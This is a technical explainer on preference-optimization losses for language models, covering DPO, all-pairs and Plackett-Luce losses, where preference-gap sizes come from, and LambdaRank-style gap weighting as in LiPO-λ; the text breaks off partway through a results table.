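# Weighting ranking losses by the size of the preference gap between candidate outputs

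## Ranked responses and the losses that use only their order

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to write from a large body of text. Developers collect several answers to the same request, obtain a judgement of which are better, and adjust the model to make the better ones more probable. The adjustment minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model's probabilities disagree with the judgements and low when they agree. Most common losses depend only on the order of the answers. Some also use the size of the quality gap between answers, so that a large gap counts differently from a small one. Whether using the gap sizes is worth the extra trouble depends on what information an order-only loss discards.

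The data consist of a prompt $x$, a list of $K$ candidate responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$, and a score $\psi_i$ for each response $y_i$. The gap between two responses is the difference between their scores. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, because it defines a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses scores between 0 and 1, which can come from human raters or another model.

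Ranked lists take little extra work to collect, since a person can read a long prompt once and then rank several responses to it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Training often leaves much of the list unused. In the experiments in *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), a model scored five responses to every prompt, but the pairwise baseline kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, as is customary.

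### From preferences to an implicit reward

The standard account of how people choose between two responses is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 0 means even odds, 1 means 73 percent, and 2 means 88 percent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs $r(x,y)$, to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. They then train the policy to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps it close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model.

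Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the best policy for the penalized problem has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

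$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_i = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) \;-\; \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x).$$

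DPO puts this quantity where the reward model's output used to stand and trains the policy directly on the preferences.

The implicit reward measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward of 1 means that the probability has risen by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. For a response of 200 tokens (words or word fragments), this takes an average rise of only 5 percent per token, because the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

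### Three losses on three responses

Suppose a judge ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ above $y_3$, and the policy currently gives them implicit rewards of 1, 0 and -1. The policy already has the order right, but training on any of the standard losses will still push the rewards further apart.

The Bradley-Terry logistic loss on one pair, with $w$ for the preferred response and $l$ for the other, is the ordinary DPO loss:

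$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)}\big).$$

For the best response against the worst, the difference is 2 and the loss is 0.127. The middle response plays no part.

The all-pairs loss adds up the same expression over every pair in the list:

$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)}\big).$$

The loss is 0.313 for each of the two neighbouring pairs and 0.127 for the outer pair, for a total of 0.753. Many implementations divide this total by the number of pairs, which gives 0.251 here. The division matters when lists differ in length, since four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that without the division, prompts with more responses would dominate training.

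Pairs from the same prompt also need to stay in the same batch. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, their reward model overfit after a single pass, because each response could appear in $K-1$ separate updates. Keeping each prompt's pairs together prevented the overfitting and saved computation, since the model had to process each response only once.

The Plackett-Luce loss treats the ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. Writing $\hat r_{(k)}$ for the implicit reward of the response in place $k$, the loss is

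$$-\log \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\hat r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r_{(j)}}}.$$

In the example, the policy gives the first choice a probability of 0.665, for a loss of 0.408, and the second choice a probability of 0.731, for a loss of 0.313. The last choice has only one option and adds no loss, so the total is 0.721. Rafailov and colleagues also derived this version, in which $Z(x)$ cancels at every stage. With two responses, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. Its names include PL-DPO in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) and list MLE, for maximum likelihood estimation, in LiPO.

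The values of different losses are not directly comparable. Comparing how strongly each loss pushes each implicit reward up or down is more informative. This push is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to that reward.

| Loss | Value | Push on best | Push on middle | Push on worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, best against worst | 0.127 | +0.12 | 0 | -0.12 |
| All pairs, summed | 0.753 | +0.39 | 0 | -0.39 |
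| Plackett-Luce | 0.721 | +0.33 | +0.02 | -0.36 |

The middle response stands still under the all-pairs loss because its two comparisons cancel, and that happens only because the example is symmetrical.

These losses already weight pairs in a way that is easy to mistake for gap weighting. The logistic loss scales each pair's gradient by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, which is 0.12 when the policy orders the pair correctly by 2 and 0.88 when it orders the pair wrongly by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate. The weight depends only on the policy's current state, so a pair with nearly equal scores still gets a large weight if the policy orders it wrongly.

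### What the order leaves out

All three formulas use the scores only to order the responses. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two lists of scores, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). In the first, the best response is close to perfect and the worst close to worthless, while the three responses in the second are nearly interchangeable and another judge might well reverse them. With the implicit rewards above, both lists produce losses of 0.127, 0.753 and 0.721, and every push in the table is the same, so training drives the second set of responses apart as hard as the first. A hinge loss, another common choice, also ignores the size of the score gap, because it requires the preferred response in every pair to lead by the same minimum of 1.

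A single ranking determines neither the margins between responses nor an absolute scale of reward. The two score lists show this for the margins. For the scale, Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves all Plackett-Luce probabilities unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless lists "relative margins" among the things a ranking captures, meaning how much better the first response is than the third, and adds that listwise models learn an absolute scale of reward.

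Comparisons that record only order can still show the size of a preference gap if they come from many judges who sometimes disagree. If 73 percent of people prefer the first of two responses, for example, the best Bradley-Terry fit is a reward difference of about 1. This doesn't work when a single reward model ranks responses by its own fixed scores, because the order is the same every time, whether the gap is 0.02 or 0.98.

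Ties are the extreme case. The all-pairs sum skips them because it includes only pairs where one score is higher. The Plackett-Luce loss needs a complete order, so the software breaks ties arbitrarily. Suppose the scores are (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) and the implicit rewards are the same as before. The loss is 0.721 if the software puts $y_2$ second and 1.721 if it puts $y_3$ second. Training pushes $y_3$ down in the first case and up in the second. OpenAI encouraged its labelers to mark ties when two responses seemed similar, then dropped those ties before fitting the reward model.

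In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping tied pairs and assigning each a winner. For Chinese-to-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations made a clear pair. The two with the smallest score difference made a tied pair, with the slightly higher one as its winner. Adding the tied pairs to DPO lowered translation quality at nearly every distance from the reference policy, and the same happened in French-to-English translation and in summarization. It also kept the policy closer to the reference policy, which fits the theory because a pair with even odds should have an implicit reward difference of zero.

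Leaving ties out also has a drawback, because the DPO model trained only on clear pairs often gave two near-equal translations very different implicit rewards, in one direction or the other. On new translation pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward difference for tied pairs averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 8.2 and 12.0 for clear pairs. Chen and colleagues reduced this spread by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with older statistical models that allow a tie as an outcome. In one of them, due to Rao and Kupper, a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. The standard deviation on tied pairs fell to 1.3, and task performance matched that of DPO trained on clear pairs alone.

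Many developers discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3, who kept pairs in which one response was "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the similar ones. This filtering already uses the size of the gap, but before the loss is applied. Whether the data was filtered this way matters when comparing a rank-only loss with a gap-aware one, because the filter removes the pairs on which the two would differ most.

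### More responses, or more about each response

Papers in this area often conflate the claim that a policy learns more from a list of responses than from a single pair with the claim that it learns more from the preference gaps in that list than from its order. If a gap-aware loss on eight responses outperforms DPO on two, the improvement could come from the additional responses or from the gaps.

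Training on a ranked list of responses can work better than training on a single pair, even when the loss ignores the size of the preference gaps. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) trained Mistral-7B on lists of eight responses and used a separate preference model to compare its answers with those of the starting model. The trained model won 71.9 percent of comparisons when the loss used only the best and worst responses, 84.4 percent when it compared the best response with each of the others, 85.3 percent when it used all pairs, and 83.8 percent with the Plackett-Luce loss. Most of the 12 to 13 point gain came from having more rejected responses to learn from.

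On the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, using all pairs instead of the single pair gained only 3 points with the same judge. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, that model did slightly worse with all pairs (57.2 percent) than with the single pair (58.0 percent). The longer lists also require more computation, because the model processes more text for each prompt.

The all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses appear more closely matched. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that if judges choose according to the Plackett-Luce model and the true reward is linear, both methods converge, and the full-ranking version uses large samples more efficiently. In practice, Liu and colleagues found almost no difference with eight responses. The all-pairs policy won 88.5 percent of comparisons on summaries of Reddit posts, and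 the Plackett-Luce policy won 88.3 percent. On dialogue, the figures were 91.1 and 90.6 percent.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, trained policies with pairwise DPO and its Plackett-Luce version for the same number of steps and measured how well each policy's probabilities reproduced the target ranking. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation was 0.113 for Plackett-Luce and 0.100 for pairwise DPO. On two other models, Plackett-Luce's advantage was about 0.005. Equal steps may favor the ranked version, since a ranking of five contains more responses than a pair. Using the whole list seems to matter much more than which of these two losses is applied to it.

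A gap-aware loss should be compared with a rank-only loss on the same list. The gap can be added to a rank-only loss in four ways. It can multiply the loss of each pair, so that pairs further apart in score change the policy more, as in the LiPO-λ method of Liu and colleagues. It can set the margin by which the preferred response's implicit reward should exceed the other's. It can set a temperature that rescales the policy's values inside the exponentials, as in preference ranking optimization, for which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a temperature of one divided by the gap. It can also serve as a target for the policy to reproduce, for instance through a squared-error loss that pulls each implicit reward towards the response's score.

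## Where the gaps come from and how far they can be trusted

All four methods need a number for the size of the preference gap between two responses, but most preference datasets record only which response was preferred. Developers can get the number from a model that scores responses, from people who grade them, or from by-products of people's choices, such as how often they agree and how long they take. These sources measure different things, so the same pair can have a large gap by one and a small gap by another.

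### Scores from a reward model

The gap that takes the least computation to obtain is the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), scoring one response takes as much computation as generating one token. Scoring eight responses therefore takes eight such steps and yields 28 gaps, one for each pair. If the developers fitted the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, each gap is an estimate of how reliably people would choose one response over the other.

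Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the response that people preferred, which checks only the sign of the gap. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds. At each size, the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries was below one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 newly sampled summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Good accuracy is weak evidence that the gaps are right, especially once the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

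Reward models also assign large gaps to pairs that divide people. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to predict ratings from 1 to 5. Its average gap was 1.57 points on pairs where the annotators agreed on the winner. The average was still 1.34 on pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, and 0.86 on pairs where most annotators saw a tie.

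### Averaged win probabilities

Some judges read two responses together and output the probability that the first is better. Liu and colleagues used a judge of this kind for LiPO and turned its probabilities into one score per response by averaging:

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(y_k \succ y_i).$$

A response has a probability of 0.5 against itself. With three responses, the calculation might look like this:

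| | Against $y_1$ | Against $y_2$ | Against $y_3$ | Score $\psi_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.667 |
| $y_2$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.567 |
| $y_3$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.267 |

The gap is 0.10 between the first two responses and 0.30 between the last two. Each score is the chance of beating a response drawn at random from the list, so it depends on the other responses in the list. If a fourth response is added that loses to each of the others 99 percent of the time, the gaps shrink to 0.075 and 0.225, although the original responses haven't changed.

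The recipe can also be used when only ranks are known. Every entry above the diagonal becomes 1 and every entry below it becomes 0. With three responses, the row sums are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the scores are 0.833, 0.500 and 0.167. In a list of $K$ responses, the one in place $k$ gets $(K-k+0.5)/K$, so neighbouring scores are $1/K$ apart. A gap-aware loss can be computed from these scores, but their spacing carries no information about the size of the preference gaps.

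Liu and colleagues trained on such scores using OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-ranked responses, with three responses per prompt. LiPO-λ won 27.1 percent of comparisons and the all-pairs loss won 25.5 percent. That difference amounts to two or three of the 155 validation prompts, and none of it can come from preference gaps. Scores are just as uninformative when a judge names only a winner, or when all its probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

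The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the list length. Eight responses need 28 comparisons, or 56 if the developer runs each pair in both orders to cancel the judge's position bias. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains language-model agents to handle private information, uses both orders and has the judge grade each comparison from -2 to 2. Each of the $K$ responses receives its average margin over the other $K-1$ as its reward. Unlike a win-or-loss verdict, a graded margin can still vary when the winner is clear.

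### Separate ratings

Rating each response on its own is cheaper than comparing every pair. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 on a scale of 1 to 7, and $600 for 46,500 comparisons in both orders. They also collected ratings and comparisons from people, then checked whether the higher-rated response also won the direct comparison. For both people and GPT-3.5, the ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 60 percent of pairs.

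Ties account for about three quarters of the disagreement between people's ratings and their direct choices. People gave both responses the same rating in 40.8 percent of pairs, and GPT-3.5 did so in 57.4 percent. People's ratings and direct choices favored opposite responses in 14 percent of comparisons, or a third of those in which both methods produced a winner. The sign of a rating gap is therefore often doubtful, as well as its size. The disagreements were concentrated among pairs of similar quality.

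Coarse scales hide small gaps. About 80 percent of the responses in that experiment scored above the midpoint, which leaves little room to separate two good ones. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The steps of a rating scale may also be unequal, with the step from 1 to 2 mattering far more than the step from 4 to 5, though both gaps are 1. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise a similar objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, that a response rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1.

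### Strength labels

Annotators can rate the gap directly with a strength label. For HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, they compared two responses to a prompt on a scale from -3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers left out zero to stop annotators from staying neutral, though annotators could mark both responses as invalid. Under the written guidelines, "slightly better" was only for minor differences in, for example, clarity and formatting, while "much better" applied when, for instance, one response was correct and the other wrong.

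Three to five people labelled each pair independently. The researchers measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes a clash between -3 and 3 much more than one between -1 and 1. It was 0.489 for the raw labels. The researchers then filtered the data in two steps:

1. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those spanned more than two points. Labels of -3, -1, 2 and 3, for example, reduce to -1, 2 and 3, which span four. This removed 10 percent of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843.
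2. They averaged the three labels and rounded to the nearest whole number. In 22 percent of the samples the result was zero, as with -1, -1 and 1. Dropping those raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

Part of this rise is automatic, because throwing out the labels that disagree would raise agreement even if the annotators had chosen at random. The raw 0.489 is a better guide to whether a new annotator would give the same label. The second step also removes many of the smallest gaps, so the finished dataset has few examples of near-equal responses.

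The averaged labels correlate at 0.90 with the differences between the averaged helpfulness ratings of the same responses. This is much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, perhaps because the HelpSteer2 annotators rated both responses just before comparing them.

Annotators do not always agree with their own earlier judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The "slightly better" labels were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

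Grading the size of the gap adds little time once someone has read both responses. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators took 6 to 10 percent longer when they also put a dollar value on the improvement. Most of the extra expense comes from hiring several people per pair to average out the noise.

### Agreement and response time

Inferring a gap from split votes requires no grading, but several people have to be paid to compare each pair. Four annotators who can't vote for a tie can produce only three levels of agreement: 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2. Even so, in *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found agreement more useful than either strength labels or response time for training a reward model on MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair.

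Agreement measures how many people prefer a response, which can differ from how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two corrections, one that removes an obvious spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would favor both corrections, so the votes would be the same.

An even split can also mean either that nobody sees much difference or that two groups want different things. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs, and over 75 percent of the disagreements they examined involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a short answer by 1 unit and 40 percent prefer a long one by 3. The short answer wins the vote, but the long one is preferred by an average of 0.6 units. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes will favor the short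 answer however many people vote.

Response time may help with this, because people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence builds up as a random walk with average speed $v$, the difference in value between the two responses. The person chooses when the walk reaches a threshold $b$ or $-b$. The chance of choosing the first response and the average decision time are then

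$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that ignoring the times leaves only this model. The second formula adds information about large gaps. With $b=1$, raising $v$ from 2 to 3 moves the choice probability from 98.2 to 99.8 percent, a change too small to detect from a handful of votes, but it cuts the average decision time by almost a third.

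Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that choices and response times together can recover a population's average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, meaning they are equally cautious. They tested the method on simulated data and on choices between earlier and later rewards, which require little reading. When people compare two long responses, they spend much of the recorded time reading, which the basic model leaves out.

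Recording decision times takes almost no effort, but standard preference datasets rarely include them. MultiPref does, but Kaufmann and colleagues found no useful signal in them. They suspect that the annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the decision time.

### Gaps in different units

Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, the zero point of its rewards is arbitrary. The choice of zero point doesn't affect the gaps unless each reward is first put through a nonlinear function. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 0. The logistic function turns them into 0.88 and 0.50, a gap of 0.38. If both rewards were 3 higher, the results would be 0.99 and 0.95, a gap of 0.04.

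This matters because some reward models produce scores far from zero. The best one Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from -33.5 to 2.65 on a benchmark, and a response scoring -15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one. The logistic function turns -15 into 0.0000003, so most differences between scores near -15 would vanish. Applying the logistic function to the difference between two rewards avoids this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues, who needed to combine scores from several reward models, instead added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero.

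The size of the unit also varies with the annotator. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) multiplies the reward difference by a factor representing the annotator's ability, then applies the logistic function. If the true difference is 2, an annotator with a factor of 1 picks the better response 88 percent of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 picks it 73 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to the second annotator's choices would assign a gap of 1.

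Training length and regularization also affect the spread of the rewards. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so a network that already orders its training pairs correctly can still reduce the loss by doubling every reward. A gap of 3 from one reward model may therefore reflect no stronger a preference than a gap of 1 from another.

Human labels can have the same problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the -3 to 3 scale and similar filtering on 40,476 pairs, with a final kappa of 0.890. Labels from annotators at the company Scale AI cluster around -2 and 2, while those in the multilingual subset, which used another company's annotators, cluster around zero. The researchers suggest that the companies may train annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses.

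The second explanation fits the earlier dataset better, because Scale AI's annotators also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference and those labels cluster around zero. Rescaling one company's labels makes the subsets comparable if its annotators simply use stronger words, but it erases a real difference if the responses were more similar.

Squashing scores or differences into the range from 0 to 1 limits the influence of extreme values, but it also makes large gaps harder to tell apart. For example, the logistic function turns reward differences of 4 and 8 into 0.98 and 0.9997.

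Normalizing scores within a prompt means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for attempts at software tasks because its Bradley-Terry scores have no common scale across tasks. It then sets small deviations to zero and squashes the rest. Normalization gives prompts the same spread, which removes differences that a gap-aware loss should use. For example, the lists (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) both become (1, 0, -1). With only two responses, every unequal pair gets the same gap. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by one number for the whole dataset preserves the differences in spread between prompts.

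Normalizing within an annotator, as Whitfill and Slocum did with their dollar values, keeps the differences between prompts. It assumes that all annotators saw pairs with a similar range of gaps, so it exaggerates the gaps for anyone who saw mostly close pairs. It also requires annotator identities and enough labels from each person, and many large datasets have neither.

The most cautious option is to use only the order of the gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues rank comparisons by strength within groups, such as those from one annotator, so a fast annotator's times are never compared with a slow one's. This requires only that a stronger signal means a larger gap within each group. However, ranks alone can't distinguish gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 5. In theory, the order of enough overlapping gaps determines their relative sizes, but a training batch holds only a few of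 them.

### The limit on machine-made gaps

Rescaling cannot add information that the original judgements lack. A reward model trained on binary choices produces scores with decimals, but the only human judgements behind them are those choices. Whitfill and Slocum make this objection to methods that add preference strength to the loss but take the strength from such a model. Most datasets have one comparison per pair, so the data don't show how often people would choose each response. The model has to estimate this from choices between other, similar responses.

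If people almost always prefer a direct answer to an evasive one, the reward model can learn to give such pairs a large gap, and a policy trained on the gap receives information that a ranking alone omits. But the gap reflects how predictable the choice is, so a pair that differs by a spelling mistake can get the same gap as a pair that differs by dangerous medical advice.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm using only such choices can always find the policy a developer would most prefer, because the choices don't show whether an improvement on one prompt is worth a loss on another. Their theorem covers every possible set of preferences, so it doesn't establish how much is lost in a typical case. A language model can grade the difference directly, without relying on a particular set of binary choices, but the grade is the model's own estimate, so people have to compare a sample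 of its grades with their own.

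## Multiplying each pair's loss by its gap

The simplest gap-aware loss keeps the logistic loss for each pair and multiplies it by a weight that grows with the gap:

$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} w_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{-(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)}\big).$$

Multiplying each pair's loss by a human label of preference strength gives the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which some developers use to train reward models. For training policies, the best-known weight comes from work on web search and depends on both the gap and how the policy currently ranks the outputs.

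A weight scales a pair's gradient, but it doesn't set how far apart the two implicit rewards should end up. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the difference grows, whether the weight is 0.01 or 1. Weights matter when training is short, or when pairs move the policy in opposite directions. In the earlier example, 60 percent of people prefer a short answer by 1 unit and 40 percent prefer a long one by 3. An unweighted loss favors the short answer. Weighting each vote by its gap gives the short answer a total weight of 0.6 and the long one 1.2. The loss is then lowest when the long answer's implicit reward exceeds the short answer's by log 2, or about 0.69.

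### A weight from web search

A search engine ranks documents for a query much as a policy ranks responses to a prompt, and people grade the documents for relevance. RankNet, an early method for training search rankings, used the pairwise logistic loss, so every wrongly ordered pair counted equally. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) gives an example in which a list with 48 wrongly ordered pairs does better than one with 40 on standard measures of search quality, because those measures emphasize the top results.

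One such measure is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{G_i}{D(\tau_i)}, \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i} - 1, \qquad D(\tau) = \log_2(1+\tau).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the position of item $i$ in the model's current ranking. Better items have a larger gain $G_i$, and the discount $D$ shrinks the contribution of lower-ranked items. The first three discounts are 1, 1.58 and 2.

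DCG can't serve directly as a training loss. It changes only when two items trade places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. LambdaRank, which Burges, Ragno and Le introduced in 2006, gets around this by keeping the logistic loss and weighting each pair by the amount DCG would change if the two items swapped. Only their own two terms change. With $d_i$ as shorthand for $1/D(\tau_i)$, the difference between the DCG before and after is

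$$G_i d_i + G_j d_j - G_i d_j - G_j d_i = (G_i - G_j)(d_i - d_j).$$

The weight is the absolute value:

$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j|\,|d_i - d_j|.$$

The gain factor, $|G_i - G_j|$, contains the gap. The position factor, $|d_i - d_j|$, depends only on where the model currently places the two items, and the training program recalculates it at every iteration, as *A scale invariant ranking function for learning-to-rank* (2021) describes.

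LambdaRank began as a practical trick, and the LambdaLoss framework justified it in 2018. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) explains that LambdaLoss treats the ranking as a hidden variable. Training alternates between estimating the ranking from the current model and updating the model with that estimate held fixed, so the weight acts as a constant within each update. The framework also accepts measures that ignore gap sizes, so a LambdaLoss method need not be gap-aware. For example, LambdaRankIC, a method for financial prediction, weights each pair by the change in a rank correlation.

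The success of these weights in search is weak evidence that weighting by gap size helps. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) describes combining a neural network with LambdaRank as the company's first breakthrough. Each training pair contained a listing the guest booked and one the guest saw but didn't book. With only two grades, the gain factor is the same for every pair, so the weights differ only because of the position factor.

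Search data also differ from lists of responses. In Web30K, a public dataset described in *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter* (2023), a query has 119 documents on average, with grades from 0 to 4. The corresponding gains are 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, so the top grade counts more than twice as much as the next. When responses are scored between 0 and 1, the gain curve is nearly straight, and a gap at the top of the scale counts at most twice as much as the same gap at the bottom. The discount also matters less in short lists. For the same difference in gain, swapping the first two of eight items changes DCG 21 times as much as swapping the last two, compared with over 1,400 times for a list of 119.

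The original reason for the discount was that people read search results from the top, which doesn't apply to a chatbot that shows one answer. The policy also ranks responses by implicit reward, which measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, so the top-ranked response can still be one the policy is unlikely to write.

### The two score lists again

The rank-only losses treated the score lists (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) identically. The DCG weight separates them sharply. If the policy already ranks the responses correctly, the calculation is as follows:

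| Pair | Gain factor, spread list | Position factor | Weight, spread list | Weight, close list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | 0.572 | 0.369 | 0.211 | 0.0036 |
| Middle and worst | 0.407 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.0013 |
| Best and worst | 0.979 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.0098 |
| Sum | | | 0.754 | 0.0147 |

The weights of the spread list add up to about 51 times those of the close list. With the same implicit rewards as before (1, 0 and -1), the weighted loss is 0.145 for the spread list and 0.0028 for the close list. The pushes on the spread list are +0.12 for the best response, -0.04 for the middle one and -0.07 for the worst. Under the unweighted all-pairs loss, the middle response received no push.

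The weights are also all smaller than 1, but this has little effect with optimizers such as Adam and Adafactor, which rescale their updates. The base of the logarithm also has little effect, since natural logs would multiply every weight by 1.44. The rescaling preserves the ratios between the weights of different pairs.

That ratio doesn't always follow the gap. The two neighbouring pairs in the spread list both have a gap of 0.49, but one has four times the weight of the other. The curve of the gain function accounts for a factor of 1.4 and the positions for a factor of 2.8. If the policy ranked the three responses in reverse, with their scores unchanged, the weights of these two pairs would be 0.075 and 0.150, and the pair that used to have the smaller weight would have twice the weight of the other.

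In a list of eight responses, 7 of the 28 pairs include the one the policy currently ranks first. With equal gains, those 7 pairs carry 60 percent of the total weight. The weight is far more concentrated in much longer lists. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025) reports that 99 percent of the weights in a recommendation system were below 0.005, while a tiny fraction exceeded 0.3. Those few large weights dominated the gradients and sometimes caused numerical explosions.

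Search researchers usually divide DCG by its highest possible value for the query, which gives normalized DCG, or NDCG. Dividing the weights by the same value can undo much of the gap weighting. For the spread list, the highest possible DCG is 1.25, and the normalized weights add up to 0.60. A list of three poor responses with scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 has a highest possible DCG of 0.033. Its weights add up to 0.011 without the division and 0.32 with it. The normalized total is more than half that of the spread list, although the gaps are 49 times smaller. This can happen with scores that measure absolute quality, but not with averaged win probabilities, because their mean is 0.5 in every list.

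### LiPO-λ

Liu and colleagues applied the DCG weight, without normalization, to language models in a method called LiPO-λ. They posted the paper in 2024, and it appeared at NAACL in April 2025. This early result comes from small models; the main policy, T5-large, has 770 million parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and continuing helpful conversations from Anthropic's HH dataset.

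For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the starting model. A reward model with 11 billion parameters compared every pair, and each response's score was its average win probability. They trained a policy with each loss on the same lists, so the comparison with all-pairs DPO is fair. They then measured how often the policy's answer beat the dataset's reference text, as judged first by the reward model and then by PaLM 2, a separate language model from Google.

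| Loss | Reddit, reward model | Reddit, PaLM 2 | Anthropic HH, reward model | Anthropic HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on scores | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| All-pairs DPO | 88.5 | 67.1 ± 1.2 | 91.1 | 44.8 ± 1.0 |
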